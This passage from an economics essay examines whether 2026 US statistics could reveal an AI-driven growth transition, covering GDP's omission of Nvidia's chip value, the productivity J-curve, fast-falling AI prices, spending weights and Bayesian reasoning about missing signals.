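| Prices of chips and software | Rising | Fall if machines build machines | Against, though shortages may be temporary |
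| Electricity generation | Slightly faster growth (July) | Rises, if power stations can keep up | Weak sign of more data centres |
| Employment | 6,000 fewer jobs in November; unemployment at 4.0% | Unemployment rises as workers change occupation | Ageing and lower immigration explain much of the weak hiring |
| Average wages | Hourly earnings up 3.0%, below inflation | Rise or fall | Weak demand for labour, cause unclear |
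| Young workers in exposed jobs | Employment down 13% relative to less exposed work by mid-2025 | Falls where AI can replace people | Best direct evidence of substitution, in a small group |

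## Allowing for what official statistics miss and for a transition without warning

The official figures for 2026 show an investment boom and few signs that machines are taking over work in general. But those figures omit some of the AI industry's output and measure very rapid price falls poorly. Some kinds of transition would also barely affect even perfect statistics until shortly before growth took off.

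### Chips that GDP leaves out

Because GDP subtracts imports, buying an imported server leaves GDP unchanged. This misses value produced in the United States, since much of the server's price pays for chips that Nvidia designed there.

Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) traces the payments for one hypothetical chip. Nvidia pays a foreign contractor $10,000 to make the chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. The server maker builds it into a server and charges an American data centre $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value, and the two foreign companies have added $20,000 between them.

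| | What GDP should record | What GDP records |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Contribution to GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

Nvidia sells the chip while it is still abroad, so American customs officials don't record an export. The contractor also doesn't pay Nvidia for the design, a payment that would count as an export of intellectual property. The accounts include Nvidia's research spending, but not the income its designs later earn.

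Epoch AI estimates that this omission lowered measured GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the year to mid-2026. It uses Nvidia's American operating profit as a stand-in for the missing value, which could be somewhat too high or too low. The omission affects measured growth only because that profit is rising so fast. If the missing amount stayed at the same share of GDP, measured GDP would be too low but its growth rate would be right.

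If Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially, the understatement reaches 1.78 percentage points by the end of 2028. At today's GDP of about $32 trillion, Nvidia's annual profit would have to rise by nearly $600 billion in a single year, when its total profit in 2025 was about $120 billion. The projection is therefore more useful as a warning about the statistics than as a forecast.

The present gap makes little difference for 2026. Adding it to the 2.6% growth in business output over the latest year gives about 3%, which is still ordinary. Nearly all the missing value is profit, so counting it would also lower labour's share of income from 52.7% to roughly 52.4%, but a chip designer's large profit margin is not evidence that machines are doing people's work.

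Gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes, does include Nvidia's profit and could serve as a check on GDP. But it has other errors, such as missing income that people hide from the tax authorities, and in early 2026 it was 0.9% lower than GDP. International guidelines from 2025 would fix the omission from GDP by treating Nvidia's foreign sales as American exports, but the United States took five years to adopt the previous update.

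Earlier estimates of missing AI activity were of a similar size. Fortune (2025) reported a Goldman Sachs calculation that AI had added $160 billion to American output since 2022, of which GDP included only $45 billion. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* suggested that GDP would be about 0.4% higher if it fully counted investment by the five largest builders of data centres. These estimates may partly cover the same activity, so adding them together could overstate how much GDP misses.

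### Reorganisation that looks like low productivity

Companies also produce things for their own use that statisticians do not count. Suppose a firm with 100 employees takes ten of them off their normal work for a year to redesign its procedures around AI. Sales fall by 10% while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten employees are building something valuable. The next year they return to their old jobs, and the new procedures make everyone 5% more productive than before the redesign. Measured productivity then rises by 17%, from 90% to 105% of its original level.

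Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that this happens to whole economies when a general purpose technology arrives. Measured productivity first dips below its true level and later rises above it, in a J shape. When electricity arrived, factory owners took a generation to work out better layouts.

Their formula for how much productivity growth the statistics miss is, in simplified notation,

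missing growth = u · i · (growth of investment − growth of capital)

Here i is measured investment in the new technology as a share of output, and u is the uncounted investment that accompanies each measured dollar. If software investment is 2% of output, u is 9, and investment grows 5 percentage points faster than the capital stock, the statistics understate productivity growth by 0.9 points a year. If investment later grows 2 points more slowly than the capital stock, the statistics overstate productivity growth by about 0.4 points a year. Once investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms still make large uncounted investments.

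Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate u by comparing companies' stock market values with their recorded assets. Earlier research had found that a dollar of computer capital went with about $12 of market value, and they assume $10 for software and hardware. On that basis, true total factor productivity was 22% above the official figure by the end of 2017, mostly because of software. The version published in 2021 lowers this to 15.9%, according to *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026). The method attributes high share prices to hidden assets, so it overstates those assets if investors are too optimistic or companies have market power.

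The J-curve also failed to explain an earlier slowdown in productivity growth. Official annual growth fell by 1.23 percentage points after 2004. The correction increases the slowdown to 1.68 points, because the statistics had also missed a lot of growth before 2004. Large hidden investments therefore do not imply that recent growth is higher than the official figures show.

For AI, the correction could be small or very large. American investment in computing equipment has nearly tripled since 2023 to about $400 billion a year, or 1.25% of GDP. If this investment is growing 20 percentage points faster than the stock of equipment, and each dollar comes with one dollar of uncounted reorganisation, the statistics miss 0.25 points of growth a year. With nine uncounted dollars, they miss 2.25 points. The lower figure seems more plausible, because a few companies buy most of the new servers and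 rent them out, whereas the nine-dollar estimate comes from firms that bought computers for their own use.

Erik Brynjolfsson thinks the dip may already be over. In early 2026 he estimated that American productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and argued that the economy was moving into a "harvest phase". The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* points out that he also co-founded an AI consulting firm.

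His own formula makes this hard to accept for AI, because the overshoot begins when investment grows more slowly than the capital stock, and AI investment was still growing rapidly. Companies could be benefiting from earlier spending on software and the internet, which would be consistent with productivity picking up before generative AI. Growth has also slowed to 2.4% over the latest year.

Data on individual companies offer some support for a dip. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau records in which most firms that adopted industrial AI early suffered disruption at first and improved later. But when disruption slows a production line, the fall in output is real, and it counts as hidden investment only if the firm gains something lasting from it.

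### Prices that fall too fast to measure

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so they need to measure how much products have improved, which is unusually hard for AI. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the price of a given quality of AI output falls by 94% a year, so a dollar buys about 16 times as much as it did a year earlier. Official statisticians rarely record price falls of even 20 to 30% a year.

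American spending on AI computing rose by 142% in 2025, to $219 billion. Adjusted for falling prices, the output AI models produced for users grew about 39-fold. Very little of this output appears in GDP. Businesses buy much of it as an input, and GDP counts only final products. If a law firm uses AI to draft contracts, GDP includes the contracts and not the AI.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real GDP growth would have been 4 percentage points higher in 2025 if all the improvement in AI had passed into final products. They present this as an upper bound and do not think official growth figures are far wrong today. They measure AI quality by scores on standard tests, but a model that scores much better may be only slightly more useful. For example, someone who wants a short email summarized gains little from a model that can also prove theorems.

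Even with perfect data, the measured growth of real output would depend on which year's prices a statistician uses. Suppose people spend $100, including $10 on AI services. The quantity of AI services then rises tenfold and their price falls by 90%, so people still spend $10 on them, and nothing else changes. The table shows four ways to calculate the growth of total output.

| Method | Growth of real output |
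|---|---|
| Value everything at the old prices | 90% |
| Value everything at the new prices | 10% |
| Average the two, as American statisticians do | 44% |
| Spread the change over ten years and average each year | 26% in total, or 2.3% a year |

*What do GDP growth curves really mean* argues that real GDP growth mostly reflects goods that have not been revolutionized, since goods that become very cheap have almost no weight at recent prices. Updating the prices every year reduces this problem, as the last row shows, but cannot remove it if people spend a falling share of their income on the cheap goods.

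### When the fastest-growing goods lose their weight

GDP growth weights each good's growth by its share of spending, so a fast-growing good adds less to GDP growth as its share shrinks. Suppose output of one group of goods grows by 50% a year and output of everything else by 2%. Total output grows by 11.6% if the fast-growing group receives 20% of spending, by 4.4% if it receives 5%, and by only 2.5% if it receives 1%, even though output of those goods still grows by 50% a year.

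Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, shows that new goods can also lower GDP growth while making people better off. Suppose an economy produces only food, and 5% more of it every year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose number grows by 1% a year once they are established. People still get as much food as before and now have music too, so they are better off. But as food becomes abundant, they spend a growing share of their income on music, and GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%.

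AI could do this on a large scale by inventing many new products that are slow to produce at first. Trammell therefore gives an even chance that GDP growth never exceeds ten times its current rate, or about 20% a year, although he thinks machines will probably automate everything. His estimate also allows for the possibility that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources, holds growth back.

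Going back to fixed prices would not help. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output at the old price of orange juice would be enormous, but the economy would have changed little. Trammell suggests choosing a different measure for each question, such as energy use to measure how fast civilization is consuming physical resources.

This objection applies more strongly to forecasts for the 2040s than to the readings for 2026. Over a few years, people buy mostly the same things, and Trammell agrees that GDP tracks prosperity fairly well over such short periods. Changes in spending habits are therefore very unlikely to have hidden an explosion in total output since 2022.

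### Transitions that start with almost no change

Better statistics would not reveal a coming transition if it had no effects yet to measure. Trammell and Korinek note that one hypothesis, in which automated research sets off runaway growth, predicts an almost discontinuous change in economic conditions. They do not say how likely this is, but the lack of visible effects today does not rule it out. It also does not rule out a sudden change when firms can afford robots that are now slightly too expensive.

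Korinek and McKelvey describe another way growth could appear abruptly. AI companies currently compete mainly with last year's AI, which drives prices down. Once AI can replace workers more generally, its price may depend more on what those workers earn and could stop falling.

Suppose AI services make up 1% of spending and their quantity doubles every year. If their price halves each year, they remain at 1% of spending and add about one percentage point to annual growth. If the price instead stays constant and the rest of the economy does not grow, they make up 7.5% of spending after three years, and the next doubling adds 7.5 points to growth. Growth can accelerate this way without any speed-up in the technology, but customers must want twice as much every year without a price cut.

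### What a missing signal is worth

How much a missing signal should reassure us depends on which kind of transition we already thought likely. Suppose a signal, such as a clear rise in productivity growth, appears early in 80% of gradual transitions but in only 10% of sudden ones, and also appears by chance 10% of the time when no transition is coming.

Someone might give a 20% chance to a gradual transition that has already begun, 20% to a sudden one within ten years, and 60% to neither. The chance of seeing no signal is 20% in a gradual transition and 90% in the other two cases. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance of no signal gives 0.04, 0.18 and 0.54, which add up to 0.76. If no signal appears, dividing each product by that total gives updated probabilities of 5% for a gradual transition, 24% for a sudden one and 71% for neither.

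The chance of any transition has fallen from 40% to 29%, but the chance of a sudden one has risen slightly because the absence of a signal is evidence mostly against gradual transitions. The next table shows how much the result depends on the starting view.

| Starting view: gradual / sudden | Gradual, after no signal | Sudden, after no signal | Any transition, after no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
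| 35% / 5% | 11% | 7% | 18% |
| 20% / 20% | 5% | 24% | 29% |
| 5% / 35% | 1% | 36% | 38% |

All three people initially put the chance of a transition at 40%. The first should now think it much less likely, while the third has learned almost nothing. This may explain why economists and AI researchers draw such different conclusions from the same flat statistics.

More missing signals of the same kind would not change this. In the middle row, even an unlimited number of them could not lower the chance of a transition below 25%, because they cannot distinguish a sudden transition from no transition. In practice, they would provide less evidence than that calculation implies, because output, labour productivity and total factor productivity tend to move together.

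The 80% figure is also too high for the first few years. In several of the gradual examples, growth hardly changes for a decade, and reorganisation that official statistics miss could hide any change. If the signal appears early in only 40% of gradual transitions, its absence lowers the middle person's estimate from 40% to 36%. Flat productivity in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against a transition that began recently, though it is good evidence against one that is already far advanced.

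The passage of time is a better test of the sudden case. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a sudden transition within ten years, equally likely to come in any year. If five years pass without one, the chance of one by the end of the ten years falls to 11%. A theory that predicts no warning can still be wrong about the date, and people who keep postponing the date should lose confidence in the theory.

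### Evidence that could come earlier

If AI automates research before other work, its abilities should change before the economy does. Trammell and Korinek cite a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of the tasks these systems can handle doubles about every seven months. At that pace, they would go from tasks that take a person a working day to tasks that take a working year in eight doublings, or less than five years. The tests mostly cover software, where answers are easy to check, so they could overstate progress in jobs with vaguer goals.

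The amount of data machines need to learn a task is another useful measure, because a system that needs little could take over jobs for which few records exist. Trammell and Korinek estimate that people need about 10,000 times less data than machines, and cite evidence that the data machines need for a given ability halves every year. If that continued, machines would catch up in about 13 years. A sudden drop in the data they need would be a reason to expect a faster transition.

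Korinek and McKelvey propose separate national accounts for AI that track computing capacity, spending and quality-adjusted output. The most informative change would be if AI prices stopped falling while the quantity sold kept growing rapidly, since that could mean AI had begun to compete with wages. A chip shortage would also stop prices from falling, but it would probably slow the growth in quantity too. The accounts would also need better data, because AI companies rarely disclose how they divide computing power between research and customers. Korinek and McKelvey assume an even split.

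For robots, the equivalent is the full cost of getting a job done, including supervision, repairs and mistakes, compared with the cost of employing a person. A robot's list price can be misleading if an engineer has to supervise it. Large repeat orders from ordinary businesses would be stronger evidence than demonstrations or trial purchases, but by the time those orders appear, the transition might be only a year or two away.

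All these measures can also give false alarms. Suppose rapid progress on AI tests occurs in 90% of cases where a sudden transition is coming and 60% of cases where none is. Seeing such progress would then raise the odds of a sudden transition by only half, which would take a probability of 25%, for example, to about 33%. Faster algorithmic progress with the same staff and computing power would be stronger evidence, but outsiders depend on AI companies to report it.
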